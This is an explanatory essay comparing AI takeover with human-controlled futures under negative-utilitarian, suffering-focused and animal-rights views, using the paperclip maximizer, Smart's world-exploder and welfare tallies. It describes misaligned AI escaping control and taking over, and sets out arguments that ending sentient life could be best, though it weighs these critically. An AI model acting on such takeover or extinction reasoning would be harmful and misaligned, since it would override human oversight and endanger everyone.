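# AI takeover versus human-controlled futures: the verdicts of suffering-focused and animal ethics

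## What is being compared, and by what standards?

Most people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence fear that an AI system could escape control and kill everyone or push people aside, and they assume that a future run by people would be better. A small group of writers question that assumption. Some are negative utilitarians, who think that morality is wholly or mainly about reducing suffering. Some belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and give priority to suffering within it. Others are animal ethicists, who study what people owe to other species. People already raise and kill enormous numbers of animals, and these writers worry that a more powerful humanity might do so on a larger scale. Others in the same camps reply that an AI indifferent to suffering could cause more of it than people ever have.

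The dispute is hard to follow partly because its participants use "human extinction" for different outcomes, such as forests growing over empty cities or a planet covered in machinery.

### Misalignment and the paperclip maximizer

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers did not intend and would not endorse. It need not be hostile or broken in the ordinary sense. In the standard illustration, from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence (an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field) whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Because its well-meaning programmers made a mistake in designing its goals, it turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Paperclips stand for any goal that has nothing to do with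 anyone's welfare. Bostrom also argued that such a goal would tend to last, because an agent that considered replacing it could foresee that doing so would lead to fewer paperclips, and so would keep it.

An AI takeover happens when a misaligned AI gains lasting control of the world, whether or not humans survive. Bostrom raised a separate danger, that the creators of a superintelligence might build it to serve only themselves. That future could be very unjust, but it counts as human-controlled because people would still decide what the technology was for.

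### Three groups of animals and five outcomes

Farmed animals exist because people breed them. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, people have killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat since 1970, and about 70 billion a year by 2020. (The Center is a research group that works on preventing very large amounts of future suffering.)

Wild animals suffer from hunger, disease, parasites and predation. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, gives an important reason to think their lives generally go badly: many species produce large numbers of young, most of which die early.

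Future animals might include wildlife that settlers carry to other planets. A later civilization might also simulate evolution in enough detail that the simulated creatures could feel. The Center on Long-Term Risk counts both among the possible sources of vast future suffering, but notes that philosophers disagree about whether a digital mind could suffer.

What happens to each group depends on which of five outcomes comes about.

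| Outcome | Farmed animals | Wild animals on Earth | Future animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-controlled future that ignores animals | Farming continues wherever it suits people | People leave them as they are, or displace them | People may spread or simulate them without regard to their welfare |
| Human-controlled future that includes animals | People end farming, or change it so that animals live well | People may try to reduce their suffering | People weigh their welfare before creating them |
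| AI takeover that destroys animal life | None | None | Depends on the AI's goals |
| AI takeover that leaves animals on Earth | Farming ends if people die; it may go on if they survive | They live on | Depends on the AI's goals |
| Human extinction with no AI successor | Farming ends | They live on without people | None of human making |

In an anthropocentric future, animals count only so far as they serve human interests. Such a future could be technically identical to one in which they count for their own sake, since the difference lies in what the people in charge care about. Bostrom thought that all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures on Earth, should get a significant share of what a superintelligence could provide.

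The paperclip maximizer belongs in the row where animal life disappears, but not every misaligned AI does. One that needed little of the Earth's surface, or had some reason to keep living things around, might leave the forests and oceans much as they are, and predation and parasitism would continue there.

An empty future is one without any sentient beings, so human extinction alone would not produce one. A virus that killed only people would leave fish, birds and other wild animals alive. Of the five outcomes, the takeover that destroys animal life comes closest to an empty future, but only if nothing the AI builds can feel.

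"Extinction is better" and "takeover is better" are different claims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a continuing human civilization would bring 100 units of suffering, 60 of them among wild animals and the rest on farms and among people. A virus that killed every human would leave the 60. An AI that killed every human, spared the wildlife and then filled space with machines, some of them able to suffer, might bring those 60 units and another 500. Someone who counted only suffering would rank the virus above human survival, and human survival above the AI. If the AI instead wiped out the wildlife and built only machines that felt nothing, the total would be zero and the takeover would rank first. Humans die out in the last three cases, yet the totals range from 0 to 560. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor,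 opens by observing that outcomes in which humans die out could differ tremendously in how much suffering they contain.

### Ways of judging the outcomes

In Knutsson's formulation of total utilitarianism, an act is right if and only if the resulting sum of well-being, positive minus negative, is at least as great as the sum from any other available act. If P is all the positive well-being in an outcome and N is all the negative, a total utilitarian ranks outcomes by P − N. The formula doesn't distinguish between species, so a pig's misery counts toward N along with a person's.

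Strong negative utilitarians ignore P and hold that the right act is the one that minimizes N. Weak negative utilitarians count both but give suffering more weight, and the simplest version ranks outcomes by P − kN, where k is greater than one. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, describes two positions in between. On the lexical version, happiness counts, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering, however slight. On the lexical threshold version, this is true only of suffering beyond a certain point, such as prolonged agony.

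Ord, who rejects all of these views, traces the idea to Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, which says that pleasure cannot outweigh pain, especially when the pleasure is one person's and the pain another's. Popper meant this as a rule of thumb for public policy. In a reply to Popper, R. N. Smart named the view negative utilitarianism and objected that its supporters would have to favor destroying the world. Critics have raised this objection ever since.

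Other objections concern how the view ranks outcomes, apart from any killing. Simon Knutsson and Magnus Vinding, in a suffering-focused introduction, report one from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who finds it absurd that a strong negative utilitarian must prefer no world to a world of billions of ecstatically happy people, one of whom has a brief toothache. The threshold version avoids this result, but Ord argues that it needs a strange jump somewhere. Pains can be arranged in a series from agony down to a pinprick, each barely milder than the one before. If every step makes things only finitely less bad, then agony is only finitely worse than a pinprick, and enough happiness could outweigh it. To avoid that conclusion, a defender must say that at some point a barely noticeable increase in pain makes things infinitely worse, or accept a similar break elsewhere on the scale.

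Suffering-focused ethics is a wider family of views, not all of them utilitarian. Knutsson and Vinding say these views give foremost priority to reducing suffering, usually severe suffering, and that a view can be suffering-focused to a greater or lesser degree. Some views combine a duty to reduce suffering with duties to protect life and autonomy. Some apply the priority only to politics and public policy. The philosopher Ragnar Ohlsson proposed that nobody may benefit people whose lives are already acceptable if doing so means someone else's death, unbearable suffering or degradation. Much of the appeal of suffering-focused ethics comes from the idea that leaving someone in agony fails a victim, whereas declining to create an extra happy being, in Knutsson and Vinding's view, harms nobody.

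Animal rights theorists of Tom Regan's kind judge acts by whether they respect individuals, rather than by adding up benefits and harms. According to the course notes *Tom Regan, Case for Animal Rights*, any individual that is the experiencing subject of a life has inherent value, which does not depend on its usefulness to others. A right act respects such individuals and does not treat them merely as means to others' ends. On this basis, Regan (1985), in *The Case for Animal Rights*, committed the animal rights movement to ending all use of animals in science, all commercial animal agriculture, and commercial and sport hunting and trapping. Someone who reasons this way condemns commercial farming even where the totals favour it, and cannot approve of killing people on the ground that total suffering would fall.

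Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best results, so for them, knowing which outcome is best settles what anyone may do to bring it about. For others, these are separate questions. Knutsson and Vinding point out, for example, that a person can believe both that nothing in the world has positive value and that destroying things is wrong.

### S-risks and Gloor's test

Much of the suffering-focused literature on the far future is about s-risks, or suffering risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk defines these as risks of events that bring about suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", where significant means large relative to the future suffering that people can expect to influence. In practice, that means far more suffering than there has been on Earth so far. Bostrom, by contrast, defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or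 permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Althaus and Gloor describe an event that would be an s-risk but not an existential risk, in which 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy beings are added to a future with 10<sup>35</sup> happy ones. Only about one being in ten billion would be unhappy, so nearly all of the future's potential would remain, but the amount of suffering would be immense.

Whether someone should care more about preventing s-risks or about securing a flourishing future depends on her beliefs about the world as well as her moral theory. Gloor therefore calls a view downside-focused if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad outcomes less likely, and upside-focused if it mainly recommends making very good outcomes more likely. Two people who weigh happiness and suffering equally can fall into different categories if one thinks disasters are easy to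 prevent and the other thinks utopias are easy to build.

Gloor illustrated the test with imagined futures of equal length. In one, Earth goes on as it is, factory farms included. In another, space settlement fills the universe with misery. In a third, everyone on Earth is permanently happy, and in a fourth, that paradise spreads across the galaxies. Upside-focused people see the greatest difference between the small paradise and the galactic one. Downside-focused people see the greatest difference between Earth as it is and the universe of misery, so they want effort to go there.

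Gloor roughly estimates that a view becomes downside-focused when it gives reducing extreme suffering something like 100 times, or perhaps 1,000 times, more weight than creating optimized happiness. Below that range, the answer depends on the details of the view. These figures depend on how suffering and happiness are measured. Ord objects that "suffering counts more" may not mean anything definite, since there is no natural unit for comparing an hour of pain with an hour of joy. He adds that if the unit is how much each contributes to a person's own well-being, a weak negative utilitarian must sometimes condemn a trade that leaves everybody better off. Gloor partly agrees, saying that any such ratio must specify exactly what is being compared, and that nobody has yet felt either the best or the worst experiences that technology might make possible.

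One imagined future shows how far apart the rankings can be. Its population is astronomically large, and 99 per cent thrive while 1 per cent suffer greatly. If each thriving life scores +10 and each wretched one −10, a total utilitarian counts 990 − 10 = 980 for every hundred beings, out of a possible 1,000, and judges the future splendid. Multiplying the suffering by 100, the bottom of Gloor's range, gives 990 − 1,000 = −10, slightly worse than if none of these beings had existed. Multiplying it by 1,000 gives −9,010. The break-even weight is 99, the ratio of happiness to suffering in this future.

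The general rule behind that sum, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk, is that preventing extinction is good by a person's own values only if the ratio of happiness to suffering she expects in the future exceeds the rate at which she would trade one for the other. Some prominent effective altruists had privately put the expected ratio at a million to one. Althaus and Gloor thought that far too high, though they agreed the ratio was probably above one to one. Someone who gives suffering a hundred times the weight of happiness would therefore think humanity's survival worthwhile if she expected a million to one, but not if she expected ten to one.

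Gloor's placing of the 99-to-1 future follows the same pattern. Upside-focused people put it close to the galactic paradise, and weakly downside-focused people put it about level with Earth going on as it is. People who care only, or almost only, about suffering put it far towards the universe of misery, because 1 per cent of an astronomical population is still an astronomical number of victims. Regan's followers would want to know whether the thriving majority is using the suffering minority for its own ends, which the percentages don't show. Gloor argues that nearly everyone has reason to help the 1 per cent directly, but that only people strongly or exclusively concerned with suffering would count it an improvement to end their misery by a method that also removed the happiness of the other 99 per cent.

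## Does giving priority to suffering make extinction the best outcome?

Someone who would sacrifice everyone else's happiness to end the misery of that 1 per cent is close to concluding that the best possible outcome is for sentient life to stop.

1. Only suffering matters in itself. Happiness, knowledge and survival matter only so far as they make suffering larger or smaller.
2. So one outcome is better than another exactly when it contains less suffering.
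3. If sentient life goes on, some of it will suffer.
4. If all sentient life ended painlessly and for good, nothing would ever suffer again.
5. So a painless, permanent end of all sentient life would be the best outcome.
6. The right act is whichever available act has the best outcome.
7. So anyone who could bring about such an end ought to do it.

Step 5 ranks outcomes, step 7 is an instruction to kill, and only step 6 connects them. Step 3 is a factual claim. If people could abolish suffering and keep everyone alive, that future would be as good as an empty one. *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Vinding, 2020) points out that it would be better according to those who see some value in life beyond the absence of suffering.

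Milder views can also imply that extinction is the best outcome. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness outweighs extreme suffering can replace "suffering" with "extreme suffering" throughout the argument, and each step still follows. For a weak negative utilitarian, the answer again depends on the ratio of happiness to suffering she expects.

### Popper's remark and Smart's ruler

Popper remarked that ethics becomes clearer if people demand the least avoidable suffering for all, rather than the greatest happiness for the greatest number. In *Negative Utilitarianism*, a reply published in *Mind*, R. N. Smart (1958) imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Without it, some of the people then alive would certainly suffer before dying of natural causes. Using the weapon would therefore reduce suffering, so Popper's principle would make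 it the ruler's duty. Smart assumed everyone would call this wicked. He counted only the suffering of people alive on the day, and including later generations would have made the case for the weapon far stronger.

Smart then applied the same reasoning to ordinary murder. A painless killing would benefit the victim by sparing him any future pain. Mourning him would be irrational, and a state licensing system could prevent chaos. The killing need not even be painless, since the toothache and illness a man would otherwise suffer usually outweigh "the brief misery of the stiletto in his back".

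Smart admitted that his example of a ruler who blows up the world didn't quite apply to Popper's view, which included principles of tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny alongside the one about suffering. The ruler might violate both. Smart replied that these two principles hold only because breaking them leads to misery in the long run, and no one would be left to suffer after the weapon was used.

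It is disputed how much of this Popper would have accepted. According to Ord, Popper granted that the conclusion follows if minimizing suffering is the criterion of right action, but said he had never meant it as one. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, Vinding objects to Ord's suggestion that Popper intended only a rule of thumb for public policy. Popper wrote that people must consider the fight against suffering a duty, and nowhere limited this to governments. But Vinding agrees that Popper was not a utilitarian. Popper seems to have thought suffering the most urgent moral claim without accepting step 6, which Smart's objection requires.

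The objection predates 1958. Knutsson traces it to Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it in Swedish in 1955 against his own theory that some evils are too bad for any good to counterbalance.

### Benatar's asymmetry

In a footnote, Smart wondered whether the ruler would also wrong the unborn, because conscious experience may be so remarkable that nobody should deprive them of it. He found the metaphysics behind this feeling odd. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), the philosopher David Benatar denied that people who never exist miss anything. His argument compares existing with never existing.

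| | If a person exists | If she never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good, though nobody enjoys the absence |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad, because it deprives nobody |

Never existing is better in terms of pain. Contrary to what one would expect, Benatar holds that existing is no better in terms of pleasure, since the missing pleasure leaves nobody worse off. Coming into existence therefore has a disadvantage and no offsetting advantage, even if the life is blissful apart from one pinprick.

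Benatar concludes that people should stop having children and let humanity die out. He doesn't conclude that anyone should kill, because he thinks death harms people who have an interest in going on living. Suppose a woman has 10 units of suffering and 40 of happiness ahead of her (invented numbers again). Smart's ruler would count only the 10, and so would think killing her did her a favour. Benatar would also count the 40, because she exists and would lose them. Had she never existed, there would have been no suffering, and nobody would have lost the happiness. On this view a life can be worth continuing although it was not worth starting. Ord accordingly places Benatar in population ethics, the study of how to judge outcomes in which different people exist, and does not count him as a negative utilitarian.

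Critics reply that the table treats two absences differently without good reason. If absent pleasure is merely "not bad" because nobody is there to miss it, then absent pain should be merely "not good" because nobody is there to be glad of it. Benatar responds that his asymmetry explains what most people already think, for example that a couple should not have a child who would live in agony but have no duty to have one who would be happy. Vinding says both judgments are widely shared, and cites the philosopher Jan Narveson, who favoured making people happy "but neutral about making happy people". But Narveson's neutrality is weaker than what Benatar needs, because someone who is neutral about creating happy lives can have a child without thinking that she has harmed it.

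Benatar's reasoning applies to every creature that can feel, but only people can decide to stop reproducing. If everyone took his advice, the other animals would go on breeding. (He also has a separate argument for human extinction, based on the harm that people do to animals.)

### Ord's objections

Ord attacks the claim that happiness counts for nothing. He describes a utopia full of love and joy and free of suffering, whose inhabitants will lose every pleasure except muzak and potatoes unless someone intervenes. A strong negative utilitarian would have no reason to prevent this loss, because neither outcome contains any suffering. Ord thinks one would have to be crazy to accept this conclusion.

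Vinding argues that the example's wording is misleading. "Threat" and "loss" suggest disappointment, but nobody in the duller world feels even slightly deprived. Vinding proposes starting from no world at all and choosing whether to create blissful beings or perfectly untroubled ones. Choosing the untroubled ones then looks less foolish. But the new starting point does little to resolve the case of Smart's ruler, whose victims already exist. Vinding acknowledges that negative utilitarians who count frustrated preferences as well as pain may judge the two situations differently.

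Knutsson defends the claim more directly, by denying that any experience is better than neutral. When he examines the high points of his own life, such as major accomplishments, he finds mainly relief, and perhaps some excitement about what comes next. He thinks that people who report positive experiences disagree with him about how to classify what they feel. He admits that this dispute comes down to basic judgments, and he is unsure what more anyone can say. Readers who are confident that joy is more than relief have reason to reject step 1.

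Ord also argues that if only suffering counts, then, other things being equal, it is good for people to be murdered. A mother's death would be about as good as sparing her all the pain in the rest of her life, and the best healthcare system would typically be the one that saves the fewest lives. He doubts that the grief of relatives could outweigh benefits this large.

Besides grief, another consideration against a death is that a person who stays alive may prevent more suffering in others than she undergoes herself, as Knutsson and Vinding (2024) point out in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*. Vinding adds in his critique that total utilitarians have the same difficulty with anyone whose remaining life would hold more misery than joy. That is true, but a strong negative utilitarian has it with everyone, because everyone has some pain to come.

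Ord also suspects that many people who call themselves negative utilitarians really hold some other view. To test this, he asks them to choose between relieving a minor pain in a very fortunate life and giving some happiness to a person whose life is wretched. Anyone who prefers the second is at least partly moved by concern for the worst off, whether the help brings less pain or more joy. Others may see no value in creating extra people but can still think it good to preserve the lives of those who exist. Neither group needs to accept step 1.

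His hopes for the future rest on people, because he judges that the average human life contains a fair amount of well-being. Vinding objects that this leaves out other animals, which make up the great majority of sentient beings and seem to him to fare much worse. If the total suffering of all sentient beings exceeded their total happiness, and would continue to, a total utilitarian would also have to rank an empty world above the continuation of this one.

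### Killing everyone to make room for happier beings

Total utilitarians have a further problem even if the future is happy. The philosopher Dale Jamieson pointed out in 1984 that they cannot object to painlessly killing everyone now alive if equally happy people take their place. Knutsson revived the point because philosophers kept repeating Smart's objection to negative utilitarianism and had almost forgotten Jamieson's.

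Suppose that life on Earth as it is will bring 100 units of happiness and 60 of suffering. Someone could kill everybody and install sentient machines that would have 1,000 units of happiness and 500 of suffering. A total utilitarian must approve, because happiness minus suffering rises from 40 to 500, while a strong negative utilitarian must refuse, because suffering rises from 60 to 500. The total utilitarian would have to approve even if the killing were slow and brutal, so long as it caused less than 460 units of suffering. The same would be true if the present inhabitants lived in a paradise, because the replacements need only be slightly happier in total.

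Knutsson finds this worse than Smart's case. He considers killing to prevent harm among the least objectionable kinds of killing, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone who is about to commit murder. Wanting to create more happy beings seems to him no excuse at all. His comparison is most convincing when the suffering prevented is terrible. But a strong negative utilitarian must also favour painlessly killing everyone in a near-perfect world to prevent one mild, brief pain, a case Knutsson himself lists, and there preventing harm is a very weak excuse.

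Some utilitarians would answer that a good person should develop a character that makes killing everyone unthinkable, because people with that character generally do more good. Knutsson replies that the act would still be right by utilitarianism's own standard. It might even be best for a few people, such as a president or dictator, to be prepared to kill everyone if enough were at stake. Negative utilitarians can offer the same defence, but it fails for the same reasons.

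This shows only that Smart's case is no reason to abandon negative utilitarianism for total utilitarianism. It doesn't make either theory more believable, and it has no force against people who reject both. Followers of Regan would say that both the ruler and the replacer treat human beings as containers for something else.

### Suffering-focused views that avoid the conclusion

Vinding gives extreme suffering overriding weight, and accepts that in a hypothetical case it would be right to press a button that ended sentient life, if the alternative was for it to continue with the extreme suffering it now contains. He asks readers who find this absurd to imagine having to watch the being who is suffering most on Earth right now. He also asks whether they would press a button to create a world containing such suffering. If they would hesitate, he says, they should be slow to call pressing the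 first button absurd. He grants that failing to create a world is not morally the same as destroying one, which weakens the comparison. In practice he opposes any attempt to end human civilization, chiefly because he expects it would backfire and increase suffering.

Most suffering-focused views, however, include more than a concern for total suffering. According to Vinding's critique, Clark Wolf and Jamie Mayerfeld both combine a strong priority for reducing suffering with other values that would forbid destroying the world. Such pluralists reject step 6 because they think rights to life and autonomy limit what anyone may do to bring about a better outcome. They may still accept step 5 and believe, with regret, that an empty world would be better.

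People who hold that dying is bad in itself also have reason to dispute step 5. Knutsson and Vinding mention theories on which death harms a person, even if she feels nothing, because it thwarts her wish to live or cuts off her projects. On these theories, even a painless extinction would involve billions of such harms. Whether that changes the ranking depends on how much suffering extinction would prevent. Over a long enough future, the prevented suffering might still outweigh these harms, and most of them would never occur if humanity died out because people stopped having children.

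Knutsson and Vinding appeal to consent mainly as a reason to take severe suffering seriously, since its victims usually don't agree to it and often judge that nothing could make up for it. Respect for people's own judgment is also a reason not to kill those who want to go on living. It gives less guidance about animals, which can't consent to their suffering or to having it ended by death. Knutsson and Vinding suggest that it might be better to end suffering peacefully and voluntarily, without destruction.

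Restricting aggregation, the adding up of different individuals' suffering, does not by itself solve this problem. Richard Ryder, who coined the word "painism" for his view, and the philosopher Joseph Mendola both give absolute priority to whoever is worst off instead of summing everyone's pain. On their views, a billion toothaches could never justify doing something that left one person in agony. But as long as life goes on, somebody will be the worst off, and in the actual world that individual's suffering is extreme. Painlessly ending all life would remove it. Anyone who holds such a view still faces the ruler's choice unless they add some protection against killing.

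The same goes for Ragnar Ohlsson's rule against benefiting people with acceptable lives when doing so means someone else's death. It would forbid killing humanity to make room for happier successors. It does not clearly forbid a ruler from killing to rescue beings in torment, because those beings' lives are not acceptable.

Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, revised negative utilitarianism with Smart's objection in mind. His version aims to reduce frustrated needs, including the need for autonomy and the need not to suffer, rather than to minimize suffering alone. When helping some would frustrate the fundamental needs of others, his formula gives no immediate duty, and the case goes to a fuller ethical analysis. A ruler who killed people against their will would create such a conflict. This does not refute the duty to destroy, because it remains open what the fuller analysis would recommend.

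### What Smart's case takes for granted

Even someone who accepts all seven steps has learned little about any particular way humanity might end, because step 4 requires an end that is painless, permanent and includes every creature that can feel. The weapon in Smart's example doesn't meet these conditions. It destroys the human race, and he mentions animals only near the end of his note, where he asks whether the "benevolent world-exploder" would not be their saviour too. Nothing in his description of the weapon supports that. His claim that it would be bound to reduce suffering holds for human suffering but is unproven for the suffering of other creatures.

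Later writers fixed the example by supposing that all sentient beings on Earth die. Knutsson notes that even then, creatures that suffer could evolve again on Earth, and another civilization might settle the parts of space that humanity would have reached.

The difficulty is greater with artificial intelligence. Knutsson cites Brian Tomasik, a writer on reducing suffering, for the claim that only one known technology is highly likely to kill every human: artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with at least human-level ability across a wide range of fields. The same technology is also the most likely to replace people with a far larger number of sentient beings. A system that needed resources for its goals might spread beyond Earth and create beings that suffer in the process. Knutsson therefore doubts that killing everyone with such an AI would ever be the best choice for a negative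 utilitarian. He allows one exception, where someone is sufficiently confident that the AI's values would lead it to kill painlessly, leave no animals behind, build nothing that could feel, and prevent sentient life from starting again.

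## Does human treatment of animals count in favour of a world without people?

Smart's ruler kills people to spare them pain, but other philosophers have asked whether the world would be better without people because of the pain they cause to animals. People inflict great suffering on the animals they farm and catch, and will probably go on doing so. These philosophers' argument is that the good things people bring into the world don't make up for this harm, so in this respect, at least, the world would be better without them.

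The argument counts good things as well as bad, so people can accept it without being negative utilitarians. However, the only harm it considers is the harm people do, and it leaves out any suffering wild animals would still experience after people were gone.

### How many animals people kill

People slaughtered 87,896,729,120 land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which draws on official figures from the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations. That was about 1.85 per cent more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87 per cent. The great majority were chickens, followed by 4.2 billion ducks, more than sheep, pigs and cows combined. The total is less exact than it looks, because some countries report late or not at all for some species. According to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion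 land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*, it also omits other deaths in farming, such as those of male chicks in the egg industry.

The FAO records fish only by weight. Its *SOFIA 2026* (2026) puts world production of aquatic animals in 2024 at 195 million tonnes, with just over 100 million from farms and about 92 million from capture fisheries. To convert tonnes to individuals, researchers estimate how much a typical fish of each species weighs when it dies. Using this method, Mood, Lara and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually*, estimated that 124 billion farmed fish (range 78 to 171 billion) were killed in 2019, nine times as many as in 1990. For wild fish, Mood and Brooke (2024), in *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually*, estimated an average catch of 1.1 to 2.2 trillion a year between 2000 and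 2019. The researchers work for animal welfare organizations, but they published in a peer-reviewed journal and their ranges are wide. Neither estimate includes shrimp.

These are counts of deaths, and the harm behind each death differs. A chicken raised for meat may suffer for most of its few weeks of life. A wild anchovy lives free until it is caught, so the harm people do to it is in killing it, often slowly.

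### May's tragedy

In an essay for the *New York Times*, May (2018), in *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, compares humanity to a tragic hero, someone who commits a serious wrong and still keeps the audience's sympathy. Todd May is an American philosopher. The wrongs he has in mind are climate change, the spread of people into ecosystems that would otherwise be intact, and factory farming. Predators also kill cruelly, he says, but no other species does so on anything like this scale. Against that he sets what only people bring to the planet, mainly art, science and a reasoned wonder at the world. He thinks it would be a real loss if these ended, even with nobody left to miss them. (Benatar, given his view of absent pleasures, would disagree.)

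May weighs the two sides by asking how many human lives it would be worth sacrificing to save Shakespeare's works, and answers that one would be too many. He also imagines a bomb in the Louvre, with rescuers able to save either several people or the art, and doubts that many readers would seriously consider saving the art. He argues that if a few human lives outweigh such treasures, the suffering of billions of animals must outweigh them too, unless there is a profound moral gap between humans and other animals.

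In the Shakespeare case, a person may refuse to sacrifice someone for the plays because she thinks killing innocent people is forbidden, whatever the benefit, so her refusal doesn't show how much the plays are worth. The Louvre case avoids this problem, since the rescuers only choose what to save. But both cases weigh lives against art, and human extinction would end the lives as well. May would therefore also have to count the enjoyment people get from being alive, which the essay hardly mentions.

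He concludes that human extinction might make the world better off and still be a tragedy, but adds, "I don't want to say this for sure". He does not ask anyone to die. People now alive have much to lose, and ending their lives would cause great suffering, whereas people who are never born lose nothing.

May returned to the question in a book, *Should We Go Extinct?* (2024). In his own summary of it, May, in *5 Vital, Moral Questions About Perpetuating the Human Race*, adds happiness to the human side of the scales. People can take pleasure in finishing a project or in looking forward to something, which other animals can do much less, if at all, and he thinks most human lives contain more happiness than unhappiness. On the other side he puts the roughly eight billion chickens, 130 million pigs and 32 million cows that Americans slaughter each year. (He also reckons that each American eats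 a cow a year, or 65 in a lifetime. That doesn't fit his own total, which comes to about a tenth of a cow each, or six or seven in a lifetime. Chickens make up nearly all of the count either way.)

In the book, May concludes that people have a better claim to exist if they greatly reduce factory farming, deforestation and the other harms, and that the world might be better off without them if they don't. In Daily Philosophy's *Better for Us if You Leave Now*, the philosopher Ian James Kidd finds May torn between urging people to reform and wondering whether they should disappear. Kidd also notes that it's hard to say how much the world gains from human experiences of truth and beauty, while the cruelty is horribly definite.

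### Benatar on what people do

In *The Misanthropic Argument for Anti-natalism* (2015), Benatar argues against having children because of the harm they will do to others. His better-known argument is about the harm that life does to the child. He argues that people have a presumptive duty not to create new members of a species that causes, and will probably go on causing, vast amounts of pain, suffering and death. Since humans are such a species, he concludes, people have a presumptive duty not to have children. Strong enough reasons on the other side can override a presumptive duty.

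Benatar supports the claim about humans by pointing to genocide, everyday cruelty and pollution, but the largest numbers are for animals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his figures of over 63 billion land animals and about 104 billion aquatic animals killed each year, and at least 1,690 animals eaten by the average meat-eater in a lifetime. His aquatic figure is probably far too low, since the bottom of Mood and Brooke's range for wild fish alone is more than ten times as high. He supports the duty by asking readers to imagine people who bred a new kind of animal as destructive as humans, since almost everyone would condemn the breeders.

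A parent might reply that her child will do enough good to make up for the harm. Benatar answers that the good would have to outweigh the harm to animals as well as to people, and that even saving two lives doesn't make up for one murder. He adds that benefits to future generations cannot count, because there would be no future generations if everyone did their duty. This last answer is doubtful, because a parent deciding today knows that other people will go on having children whatever she does, and her child may well help those children. Benatar allows that an exceptional child might do enough good, but thinks parents can rarely know this beforehand.

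The argument depends on what the child is likely to do. A couple who raise a vegan child can expect to avoid most of those 1,690 deaths, though the child may later change her mind. The argument is also only a reason for people not to have children themselves, and it doesn't justify killing or stopping others from reproducing. According to The Ethics Centre's *anti natalism the case for not existing*, Benatar says that people who share his view should oppose the "fascism" in ecofascism, even if they agree that humans are bad for the environment.

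### Crisp's asteroid

In *Would Extinction be so Bad?* (2021), the Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp imagines a huge asteroid that will end any possibility of life on Earth unless someone deflects it. The impact would be bad for most people alive, whose lives are good for them, but it might be good for a patient dying in pain that drugs cannot control. If the asteroid misses, vast suffering will follow, much of it among animals, who far outnumber people.

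Crisp, borrowing a test from the philosopher C. I. Lewis, asks whether you would accept an offer from God to live through every painful and pleasant experience that will ever occur if the asteroid misses. He says he would not jump at it. He then argues that it is reasonable to think no amount of pleasure or other good could make up for an hour of torture by electric shock. Anyone who agrees should conclude that the best outcome is for the asteroid to hit. Crisp suggests that readers may resist this conclusion because they don't grasp how bad agony is. Victims say they cannot convey it, and some cannot recall it properly once it has stopped. But the same ignorance should make everyone cautious, including those who feel sure that nothing could outweigh the hour.

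In Crisp's argument it doesn't matter who causes the agony, so an hour of it in the jaws of a wild dog counts as much as an hour in a slaughterhouse. His reasons for letting the asteroid hit would therefore still hold if farming ended, while May's might not. Crisp claims only that extinction might be good, and that the question deserves far more attention than it has had.

### Adding up human and farmed-animal welfare

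May and Benatar say that the harm outweighs the good without trying to measure either. Effective altruists have argued over an informal calculation of both for people and the most common farmed animals between 1961 and 2021. For each species, it multiplies the number alive at a given time by the species' welfare range and by its members' average position within that range, from −1 (the worst possible life) to +1 (the best). The welfare range is the distance between the best and worst states that a member of the species can experience, with the human range set at 1.

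The welfare ranges come mostly from Rethink Priorities, a research organization, which puts a chicken at 0.332 and a salmon at 0.056. The averages are guesses guided by a charity's index of animal welfare. For people, the average rises from 0.4 in 1961 to 0.6 in 2021, while for chickens and fish it stays at −0.5 and −0.44. By 2021 there were more than four farmed chickens and more than ten farmed fish and shrimp alive for every person. Rounding those ratios down to four and ten, and treating all ten aquatic animals as salmon, gives the following sum for each person on Earth.

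| | Number per person | Welfare range | Average welfare | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 1 | +0.6 | +0.60 |
| Chickens | 4 | 0.332 | −0.5 | −0.66 |
| Farmed fish | 10 | 0.056 | −0.44 | −0.25 |
| Total | | | | −0.31 |

The suffering of chickens alone cancels out all human happiness. If the ten aquatic animals were all shrimp, which have a lower welfare range, the total would be about −0.19. The full calculation also includes pigs, cattle and other animals. In it, total welfare was positive for roughly the first twenty years, when there were far fewer chickens, then became negative and fell at an increasing rate.

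The result depends heavily on the welfare ranges. On these figures, three chickens have as much capacity for welfare as one person, which many people would reject. Halving the chicken's range to 0.166 raises the total to just above zero. Rethink Priorities also assumed that welfare consists only of pleasure and pain, and has suggested that the gap between people and animals might be three times as wide if friendship, knowledge and other goods count in their own right. Dividing every animal's range by three may not matter much when choosing between animal charities, but it changes the total here from −0.31 to +0.30.

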